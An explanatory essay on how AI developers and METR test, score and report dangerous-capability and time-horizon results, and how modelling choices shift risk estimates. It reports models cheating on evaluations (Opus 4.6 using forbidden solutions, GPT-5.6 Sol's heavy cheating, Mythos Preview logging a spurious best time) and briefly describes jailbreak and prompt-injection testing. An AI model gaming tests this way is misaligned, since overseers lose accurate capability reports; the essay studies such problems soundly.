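# How developers' modelling choices affect their self-reported AI risk estimates, and the rules proposed to constrain them

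## How developers estimate and report the risk of their own models

The companies that train the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also assess how dangerous those models are. They test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether it could speed up the research that produces its successors. They publish a verdict, often a phrase such as "low" or "very low", and decide whether to release the model. Outsiders run some of the tests, but the developer interprets the results and writes the conclusion. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), most of what the public learns about AI risk comes from the companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves.

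*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review led from the University of Oxford, finds no stable scientific consensus on how to do this work, and finds that developers' practices often depart from established risk management. Developers therefore repeatedly have to make discretionary assumptions, which are choices between defensible options that affect the result.

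### The documents

A safety framework is a developer's own policy stating which capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's, which is voluntary, is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, after its Astra model neared the critical level for cyber capabilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

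Each framework contains capability thresholds, the levels of a dangerous capability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, for example, covers known chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and deploy a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

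A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model, reporting its capabilities, its safety tests and the release decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, is more than 240 pages long. A risk report is a periodic document in which the developer argues how much risk its models pose, given their capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic's second, the *Risk Report* (2026) of August, has a section on misalignment, meaning models that act on aims their developer did not intend. In that section, Anthropic argues from eight numbered claims, the first being that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, then lists limitations and gives an overall rating.

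### From a test run to a release decision

The April card describes most of the process for one test, which consists of two long virology tasks that Anthropic developed with three outside firms. In these tasks, a model works through the design steps for acquiring a dangerous pathogen. Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several snapshots, which are versions of the model saved at different points in training, and on a "helpful-only" version without the safeguards that make a model refuse. It gave the model software tools and rewrote the prompts after studying where earlier attempts had failed. Such efforts to bring out a model's full capability are called elicitation.

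Anthropic then reported the highest score that any snapshot reached on each test. On the first virology task, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.79, which put them on opposite sides of the company's 0.80 threshold for "notable capability". Reporting the best snapshot's score is the cautious choice, because an average over the same snapshots could not be higher. If the average had been lower by more than 0.01, using it would have put Mythos Preview below the threshold too.

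Other evidence was mixed. Both models scored well above 0.80 on the second virology task. But when biologists with doctorates used Mythos Preview to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, their protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures out of a possible 18, while Anthropic's threshold for a notable result was fewer than 1.8. A panel of more than a dozen experts gave the model a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, the score Anthropic treats as a meaningful signal of CB-1 capability.

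Anthropic combines these results by judgement rather than with a formula. Its subject experts write up their findings, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination. For CB-1, the company wrote that it was hard to be confident either way. It applied strong safeguards regardless and rated the remaining catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible".

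Some thresholds require developers to interpret test scores further before deciding whether a model has crossed them. In the April version, Anthropic's threshold for automated research concerned the pace of AI progress, roughly whether AI had compressed two years of progress into one. No single test measures this, so the developer has to fit a curve to the scores of successive models, read the rate of progress from its slope, and then judge how much of any speed-up AI itself caused. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was above the earlier trend, attributed the excess to factors other than AI-accelerated research, and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

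Anthropic's earlier system cards used a set of automated research tasks as a rule-out evaluation. Failing such a test shows that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but passing does not by itself show that the model has it. Mythos Preview beat the best human scores on every task, so the tasks could no longer rule out the capability. Anthropic was left with performance trends, which it called "highly noisy and backward-looking", and its staff's impressions, which it called "inherently subjective".

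The release decision follows only loosely from these assessments. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale and offered it to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity, noting that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The paper cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model OpenAI has held back.

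The public sees the final results of this process more clearly than the intermediate steps. The April card gives the best score, the threshold and the verdict for the virology task, but not the scores of the other snapshots. The public and private versions of the August risk report differed in tone on an important point, which was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding it up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a true figure above two was plausible. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the private version and calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

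METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders have little evidence to settle whether they had. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted in a statement carried by ETV Bharat that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

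### Errors, defensible choices and convenient ones

A reported risk can be too low because somebody made a mistake. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers, the filters that block dangerous biological content, were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, and the company did not notice for eleven months. Its February 2026 verdict had assumed more protection than existed, and in August the company revised that verdict for the worse. Nobody defended the original verdict once the facts were known.

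Some modelling choices are discretionary, and no fact could correct them. For example, to estimate how much a model helps a weapon-maker, a developer must choose a baseline for what the weapon-maker could do without it. Anthropic chose the tools available in 2023. A baseline of today's tools, including rival chatbots, would presumably make the same model look less dangerous. There is a case for either baseline. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out that it is unclear which is right, and that counting competitors' systems could let every company excuse its own recklessness by pointing to the others.

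The third possibility is that a developer adopts or keeps an assumption because of the answer it gives. This can happen without lying. An analyst who checks alarming results three times and reassuring ones once will drift towards reassuring results while believing every number. The assumption itself may be defensible. Choosing it is manipulation because of the reason for the choice, which is the hardest part to see in a published report.

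A model reaches Anthropic's CB-2 threshold if it can "significantly help" capable groups make novel weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic conceded that on a "very literal reading" Mythos Preview and many other models already do so, since they make such groups more productive in general. The company instead took the threshold to mean a step change, comparable to continuous access to a world-leading expert. By that standard Mythos Preview fell short, and Anthropic said it would probably reword the policy to match. Its reasons are decent. A threshold for novel weapons would be meaningless if every model that passed CB-1 passed it too, and the stricter reading resembles wording from an earlier version of the policy. But the stricter reading also meant that Anthropic did not have to declare the threshold crossed, and outsiders cannot tell from the published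 reasons whether Anthropic arrived at them before or after the result.

To tell whether a developer used reasonable judgement or picked a convenient assumption, a reader would need to know when the developer fixed the assumption, which alternatives it tried, and what results those alternatives produced. Conventional risk management at least makes the timing clear. In the standard process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before any analysis. Even plain errors are hard for outsiders to see, and the public learned of the classifier gap because Anthropic disclosed it.

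Nobody can measure the true risk directly, so a developer's estimate can't be checked against it. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 per year and a critic puts it at 1 in 100. A year without a catastrophe has a probability of 99.9% under the developer's estimate and 99% under the critic's, so it is very weak evidence for the developer's estimate, favouring it by a factor of about 1.009. After ten such years, the factor is still below 1.1.

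Koessler and colleagues add reasons why risk is harder to estimate for AI than for older industries. There are few past incidents to count, and researchers understand poorly why the systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. OpenAI aims to write safety cases, structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough, but it acknowledges in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. So a reported risk can be called "too low" only by comparison with somebody else's estimate, as METR's review allows, or with later events, as happened with the classifiers.

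### The incentive to estimate low

Koessler and colleagues wrote about risk thresholds, which, unlike capability thresholds, directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI company might likewise commit to releasing a model only if the estimated chance of some disaster is below a stated figure.

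A fixed risk limit commits a company in advance to how much risk it will accept. Without one, the company can look at its estimate first and then decide that the risk is acceptable. But a fixed limit also gives the company a reason to lower the estimate, since its staff know that a result above the limit could block the launch. The paper warns that companies can use the uncertainty and subjectivity of risk estimation to get the result they want, "with an added veneer of plausibility".

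Suppose a developer may release a model if it calculates that the risk is 1% or less, and three defensible sets of assumptions give 0.5%, 0.9% and 2%. A developer that wants to release the model can use either of the first two sets. The wider the range of defensible assumptions, the less the limit restrains developers. A reader who sees only the 0.5% estimate can't tell that another defensible set of assumptions gives 2%.

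This is an argument about motives, and the paper offers no case of an AI company that did it. The nearest evidence comes from banks, which calculate some of their own capital requirements. Developers also have reasons not to understate risk. A developer is the first to use its own models and the first to suffer if they misbehave. Before wide internal use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review, its first, to gain assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. In the filing for its share offering, Anthropic warned that incidents could bring lawsuits, regulatory scrutiny and reputational harm even where no real damage followed, and that abandoning its safety commitments could cause a crisis among its staff and with the public, according to TRT Haber's Turkish report *Biyolojik silahlardan şantaja*. It also warned that models might develop too fast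 for adequate safety measures, according to Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). Companies have reason to disclose risks to investors in full, because investors may sue over one that was left out.

These pressures are strongest for failures that happen soon and that people can trace to the developer. They are weaker for a small chance of an enormous harm that falls mostly on others, and an estimate of that kind of risk can be ten times too low for a decade without anyone noticing. The incentive argument still mostly holds for such risks.

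The paper nevertheless favours risk thresholds. A threshold obliges a company to act on its estimates, and it lets regulators demand an outcome without prescribing the safeguards. To guard against estimates that are too low, the paper proposes either that regulators check the figures or that companies bring in more assessors, including outsiders, and split the question among them. For example, one assessor would estimate how much a model helps with acquiring a pathogen and another how much it helps with releasing it, so that no single person controls the total. The paper also recommends that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. For now, it advises companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds and to rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because capability tests give much less uncertain results than risk estimates.

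That last premise held in 2024, when a model could still fail the tests used to rule out a dangerous capability, but it is weaker now. Anthropic's most concrete tests are saturated, and its officers weigh noisy trends against staff impressions. Judging that a model is below a capability threshold therefore leaves much of the same room for a convenient answer.

The choices with the most room in them are these:

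- how hard to push a model in testing, how many attempts to allow, and which runs to count
- which curve to fit to the scores, and how much to smooth it
- which past period to measure acceleration against, and how much of it to credit to AI
- where to set a threshold, how to read its wording, and how much doubt to tolerate before declaring it crossed
- which probabilities to use in turning a test score into a chance of harm

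## How tests are run and scored

Before a developer has any scores to analyse, its testers decide which prompts and tools the model gets, how long it may work, how many times it may try, whether its safeguards are on and which runs count. These decisions matter most when an evaluation is meant to rule out a dangerous capability, because a model that fails with poor tools may still have that capability.

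### Prompts, tools and budgets

A language model on its own only produces text. For long tasks, testers connect it to a scaffold, which is software that lets the model run programs, receive their output and continue for many steps. In one case published by Anthropic, a different scaffold more than doubled a model's score.

In the kernel task, the model had to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy calculations on a chip. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about one hour for a 4-fold speed-up, eight hours for a 200-fold one and 40 hours for a 300-fold one. Claude Opus 4.6's best speed-up was 190-fold with the standard scaffold, just short of the eight-hour threshold, and 427-fold with an experimental scaffold, well past the 40-hour threshold. The choice of scaffold alone determined whether the same model appeared to do less than a working day of expert work or more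 than a working week.

The scaffold also affects comparisons between models. Mythos Preview's best speed-up was 399-fold, which is twice Opus 4.6's result with the standard scaffold but slightly below its result with the experimental one. A reader could therefore see a large jump in capability or none, depending on which Opus 4.6 result they use.

Both scaffolds are defensible. Keeping one scaffold for years lets a developer compare its models fairly. But people who misuse a model, or use it to speed up AI research, will look for the best tools they can get, and those tools improve after the model's release. When Anthropic first published the two figures, in its February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, it described the higher one as a sign of "some capability overhang", meaning ability that ordinary tools do not bring out. The company based its safety verdict on Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey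 of 16 staff rather than on either figure, and in April it did not use the kernel results to decide whether Mythos Preview had crossed its threshold for automated research.

Giving a model more tools does not always improve its results much. In the virus-protocol trial, biologists using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures. To check whether the trial had understated the model's ability, Anthropic also ran the model five times without the biologists and with more tools. Those protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures, which is only slightly better, though five runs is a small sample.

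Time limits have a similar effect to tools. In one outside test, Mythos Preview had to rediscover five insights from an unpublished machine-learning project. It found four, and Opus 4.6 found two. The experiments took so long that the testers could allow only a few. Anthropic attributed the missed fifth insight partly to the time limit and described the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

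Time limits also differ between trials. Biologists using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, while those using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, so the newer model looked less helpful. But the Opus 4.5 group had four days to complete 16 working hours, and the Opus 4.6 group had three. Anthropic cautioned that the conditions might explain some of the difference.

Limits on a model during testing are sometimes accidental. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug that had restricted models to 200,000 tokens of text at a time (a token is a word or part of one), even when they could handle a million. A bug like this can make a model look weaker than it is, but when Anthropic repeated the tests on Opus 4.6, the scores barely changed.

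### Repeated attempts

A model that succeeds once in 20 tries can look harmless or dangerous depending on how many tries the tester allows. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent. The chance of failing once is 1 − p, and the chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

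With p = 5% and k = 20, this is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 26% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 79% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 99% | 99.9% |

The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the threat. A person trying to break into a computer network can usually try again after a failure and knows when an attempt has worked, so success within many attempts is a fair measure. A person with 20 different protocols for making a virus can't tell which one is sound without a laboratory, so extra attempts help much less.

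Anthropic used several scoring rules in its February card. It counted a cyber challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded. It reported the best of five attempts on the virology tasks and the best of 30 on most of the automated research tests. But on 45 hard software problems, it averaged ten trials. Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 problems on average, against a threshold of 22.5. If Anthropic had reported the best of the ten trials instead, a single trial two problems above this average would have put the model above the threshold. Anthropic had a good reason to average here, because the threshold concerned whether a model could "reliably" do such work, but a reader who misses the change of rule will misjudge how close the model came.

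A best score also improves with the number of attempts, even when the differences between attempts are due only to chance. Anthropic gives an example from its staff's use of Mythos Preview. After speeding up a program, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, and recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best. The program had not improved, and the stable median in the model's notes was about 7.58. For the same reason, the best of 30 attempts by one model is not comparable with the best of five by another.

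The formula holds only if every attempt has the same chance of success, so it applies to one task at a time. It gives answers that are too high when applied to the average score on a whole test. Suppose a test has two tasks, one that a model always solves and one that it never solves. The average is 50%, and the formula gives 94% after four attempts, but the true figure is still 50%.

Real scores show the same pattern. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a secondary account of OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in a software analysis test on the first attempt and 68.7% within four attempts, whereas the formula would predict 96%. Many of the remaining tasks were probably beyond the model, so more attempts would have added little. Failure across many attempts is therefore much better evidence that a model lacks a capability than a single failure is.

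### Testing with and without safeguards

A model with refusal training and content filters may score close to zero on a weapons test that it could pass without them. The low score is evidence about the safeguards, but not about what the model could do for someone who got around them or stole the model.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argued in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should publish test results both with and without safeguards, because the right response depends on the combination. If a model has dangerous knowledge but refuses reliably, a company might offer it through its own servers, but should not publish its weights, the files that would let anyone run and alter it. If the model has the knowledge and refuses poorly, the company needs stronger safeguards before any release. A model that lacks the knowledge and refuses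 poorly may be safe today, but its developer has learned that the same safeguards would not hold for a more capable successor. Testing only without safeguards would not reveal this weakness.

The paper includes a small experiment on four models from 2024. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the models almost never refused. They then had the questions rewritten as open requests, kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75% for knowledge, so a knowledge test alone would have made them look about equally risky, but GPT-4o complied with half of the unsafe requests and o1 with only 10–15%.

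GPT-4o's 50% figure is based on 39 requests, so it has a margin of error of about 16 points either way. Bowen and colleagues offered the numbers only as an illustration. They also tested versions of Meta's Llama models that had been altered to refuse less. Llama 3.1 70B scored 64% on the chemistry questions both before and after the alteration, while its refusal rate on a separate set of harmful requests fell from 85% to 6%. This supports the paper's main premise that a model can stop refusing without losing its knowledge.

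When the paper appeared, OpenAI's system card for o1 was the only one it found with detailed results from tests both with and without safeguards. Google had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with safeguards. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version but had not defined the term.

Developers still run some tests with safeguards and others without them. Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on Mythos Preview both with and without trained-in safeguards but published only the best scores, so readers can't see how much the safeguards achieve. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the settings vary from test to test. The company measured resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) without its product filters, and acknowledged that this covers only one layer of protection. It ran its tests for users under 18 with the protections for those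 users in place. According to noze, the highest cyber scores come from a version that has no production safeguards and isn't available to the public.

OpenAI also tests its safeguards against repeated attempts. In one jailbreak test, an attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This standard is much harder to meet than one based on average performance. In a separate test, OpenAI measured resistance to prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document are meant to redirect the model. Astra resisted 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%. If attacks were independent, 100 of them would still have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 98% at the earlier rate.

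One objection to reporting results both with and without safeguards is that it takes extra work. Developers often train a model to be useful and to refuse at the same time, so a version without safeguards may not exist until somebody builds one for the test. Keeping such a version also creates a security risk, which Bowen and colleagues would manage by restricting access. Human trials are especially slow, so Anthropic ran its trials of Mythos Preview on a single helpful-only version from an earlier stage of training. Critics could add that testing with safeguards is sometimes unnecessary, since a model that lacks a capability without safeguards can't gain it with them. Bowen and colleagues answer that refusal tests show whether the safeguards are ready for the next model. That justifies automated refusal tests, which take little effort, but hardly justifies a second round of expert trials.

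The other objection is that detailed results could help attackers, for instance by showing which model is worth the effort of breaking. Bowen and colleagues propose letting companies publish only whether a model crossed each threshold and give the details confidentially to government AI safety institutes, which would publish summaries. This would protect dangerous information but hide close calls such as the first virology task, where Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 scored just on either side of the threshold.

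### Excluded runs and cheating

Testers also have to decide what to do with runs in which the software crashed, the grader malfunctioned or the model cheated. A model cheats when it gets a high score by breaking the rules of the task or exploiting a fault in the test. Suppose that in 30 runs a model succeeds honestly in 12, fails in 12 and cheats in six. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards the six runs, and 60% if cheating counts as success.

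When a developer reports its best score, a single undetected case of cheating can set the published result. In February, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had used forbidden solutions in two parts of a kernel test. It believed that faults in its tests, including rule violations, did not change the overall picture, partly because it ran 30 trials and usually reported the maximum. Reporting the maximum helps with faults that lower scores, but it makes cheating a bigger problem because cheating raises them, although the error at least overstates the danger. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic excluded every run its checks had flagged and had people review every run that set a best score.

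Cheating caused a far larger problem in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time, and METR calculates it by fitting a curve to successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same scaffold, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which Sol cheated.

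| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these estimates a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so the two higher estimates are far longer than any task METR tested. The lowest estimate would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview.

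Every way of scoring runs in which the model cheated has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure can make a model look less capable than it is, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with days of work that it did not do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR's standard rule at least cannot have been chosen for the result it gave, because METR adopted it before testing Sol. But METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats, so even under a fixed rule the result would depend on which prompts were chosen.

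METR also excludes some human attempts when it times skilled people on its tasks to establish how long each one takes. Some people fail, often for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, and METR leaves those attempts out. If it instead treated a failed five-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than five hours, its tasks would count as longer. If it hired top engineers, its tasks would count as shorter, since they would finish sooner. One of the main authors on METR's original time-horizon paper estimates that conventions of this kind could change a time horizon by a factor of more than 1.25, which is small compared with the differences for Sol.

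METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based its view of Sol's capabilities on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

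## Curve fitting, smoothing and averaging

After testers score the runs, an analyst turns hundreds of successes and failures into a few numbers, usually by fitting a curve or taking an average. Two reasonable methods can give quite different numbers for the same runs.

In March 2026, METR recalculated its time horizon results under a range of other assumptions and published the new results, which show how much an analyst's choices can change the estimate. Because METR is an outside evaluator, this is not evidence that a developer has abused that freedom. Developers that fit curves to their own scores face the same choices, but outsiders can check those choices only if the developer releases its data, as METR does.

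### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's test suite at the time had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each AI model typically attempted each task eight times. The curve that METR fits to the results assumes that the chance of success, p, falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and h and β are two numbers that METR fits separately for each AI model. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) if β = 1, but cuts them by only about a third if β = 0.6.

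METR picks the h and β that make the observed results most probable. In practice it maximises the weighted log-likelihood, which is the sum over all tasks of:

w × [S × log(p) + (1 − S) × log(1 − p)]

S is the share of attempts that succeeded on a task, p is the curve's prediction for that task, and w is the task's weight. Some tasks are close variants, so METR groups them into families and sets each task's w to one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 variants counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

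The logarithm heavily penalises confident mistakes. If the curve gives a 90% chance of success and the AI model fails, that attempt contributes −2.3 to the sum. If the curve gives 99.9%, the same failure contributes −6.9.

Once METR has h and β, it can rearrange the first formula to find the horizon at any other probability:

horizon at probability p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% chance of success, 1/p − 1 is 0.25. If the 50% horizon h is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours with a slope of β = 0.6 and 3 hours with β = 1. Two analysts who agree on the 50% horizon can therefore differ by a factor of 2.5 on the 80% horizon solely because their slopes differ.

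The two horizons are also less independent than they look, because both come from one curve with only two parameters. METR has acknowledged that getting better at very hard tasks can lower an AI model's 80% horizon, because the extra successes flatten the curve.

An AI model with a 50% horizon of two hours may always succeed on some two-hour tasks and always fail on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR does not publish 99% horizons, partly because they would depend too heavily on the method.

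### The regularisation mistake

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code maximised a slightly different quantity from the one METR intended. It multiplied the log-likelihood by 10 and then subtracted β². Subtracting such a term, called regularisation, pulls a fitted number towards a chosen value. Here it pulled the slope towards zero, so every curve came out shallower than the data alone would have made it.

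A shallower curve raises the 50% horizon of a strong AI model and lowers that of a weak one. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the data establish that a model solves 60% of six-hour tasks (odds of 1.5). With β = 1, the odds fall to even at 9 hours. With β = 0.6, they fall more slowly and reach even at about 11.8 hours. If a weaker model solves 40% of six-minute tasks, its 50% point lies at shorter tasks, at 4 minutes with β = 1 and about 3 minutes with β = 0.6.

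The mistake had therefore raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models, lowered those of the weakest, and lowered the 80% horizons of all models. Correcting it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR kept the penalty in its code but now multiplies the log-likelihood by 100,000, making the penalty negligible.

For the headline 50% figure, this error made recent AI models look more capable than the intended method would have, and made older ones look less capable. It would therefore also have made progress look slightly faster. Nobody had an obvious motive for the error. METR found it, corrected it and published the size of its effect.

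Regularisation is a standard technique, and whether it is a mistake depends on the value it pulls towards. METR saw no good reason to pull slopes towards zero, but thought it could make sense to pull each AI model's slope towards the average. When METR tried this, its predictions for tasks left out of the fit kept improving as the pull got stronger, and were best at the extreme, where all the AI models share a single slope.

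### How failures on easy tasks raise the horizon

As an experiment, METR also altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6, the model at the top of its chart in March, so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the model's record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

This happened because AI models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and METR's curve gives such failures a very low probability. With a 12-hour horizon and β = 1, the curve predicts that a model will fail a one-minute task about once in 720 attempts, compared with about once in 53 with β = 0.6. If the model actually fails once in 50, the fitting procedure heavily penalises the steep curve for its confident mistake and produces a shallow curve instead. As in the example of the six-hour tasks, a shallow curve puts the 50% point further to the right.

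When METR removed the easy failures, the fitted curve became steeper and followed the results on longer tasks more closely. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, while the 50% horizon fell. These figures imply that β rose from about 0.6 to somewhere between 0.9 and 1.

Opus 4.6 solved many of the longest tasks in the suite, and no task took people more than 30 hours, so there was little data beyond its 50% point. A weaker model's failures on very long tasks would have limited how far its 50% point could move. METR found that only Opus 4.6's horizon fell substantially in this experiment. A developer could therefore fix a few careless errors on trivial tasks, release a better model and see its published 50% horizon go down.

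### Other estimates for Claude Opus 4.6

METR then tried changes that an analyst could defend. The table shows what they do to the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method, after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | 10–15% lower (typical for recent models) |
| One slope shared by all AI models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
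| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

The shared-slope figure is worked back from METR's noise-corrected result.

METR tested about ten other ways of drawing the curve. One multiplied every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that even a trivial task carried some risk of failure. Another used a curve that approaches 100% much more slowly. Others assumed no particular formula and followed local averages. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable versions differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Compared with METR's standard curve, they mostly lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% horizon.

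To compare the curves, METR left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the missing results. The shared-slope version did best. Several others, including METR's standard curve, were roughly tied behind it, so the test could not separate them. An analyst who picked the curve with the best predictions would have reported a horizon of a little over eight hours instead of twelve.

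Apart from the curve, the estimate also depends on whether it uses all 228 tasks or only the private ones. The other 34 have public descriptions and solutions, which a developer might train on, even by accident. Leaving these tasks out changes most AI models' 50% horizons by only 5–10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of that drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five public tasks in AI research engineering. Opus 4.6 always succeeded at one of these five, which the earlier Opus 4.5 never did.

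The higher figure may well be fair. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. METR also noted that the RE-Bench tasks reward optimisation, which Opus 4.6 does unusually well elsewhere, as in the kernel task. But a handful of tasks accounted for almost five hours of the estimate, and METR said that using only private tasks would also have been reasonable.

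METR trusts its task lengths less than any other part of the analysis. It calculates that one person's time on a task falls within a factor of 3 of the task's true length about 80% of the time. When nobody had completed a task under timed conditions, METR estimated the length, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of 4. The lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimates, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length was overestimated. This inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models.

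Capping every task at eight hours is a crude way to limit the problem. METR's other approach, a technique called SIMEX, starts by making the data worse. METR added random errors to the task lengths, refitted the curve 200 times at each level of added noise, and measured how much the horizon rose on average. It then extended that relationship backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise at all:

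noise-free horizon = observed horizon × e^(−k)

k measures how fast the horizon grows with added noise. The correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, which corresponds to a k of about 0.45. METR warned readers not to rely on the exact result. Adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. The correction also extrapolates backward, beyond anything METR observed.

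### METR's case that the choice of tasks matters more

In response to its own findings, METR says that reasonable alternative modelling choices generally give estimates within its published uncertainty intervals, which are very wide. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The lowest combined estimate in METR's analysis, 5 hours and 9 minutes, is just inside that interval.

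This is a fair defence of METR, which publishes the interval next to the estimate, but it would be weaker for a developer that published only one number. The interval shows how much the estimate might vary if METR drew a different sample of tasks and attempts. Chance could move the result either way, whereas an analyst can see which way each modelling choice moves it. Someone who wanted a low figure for Opus 4.6 could use private tasks, correct for noise and report about five hours, with a sound argument for each step. Someone who wanted a low 80% figure could keep METR's standard curve, since most of the alternatives raise it.

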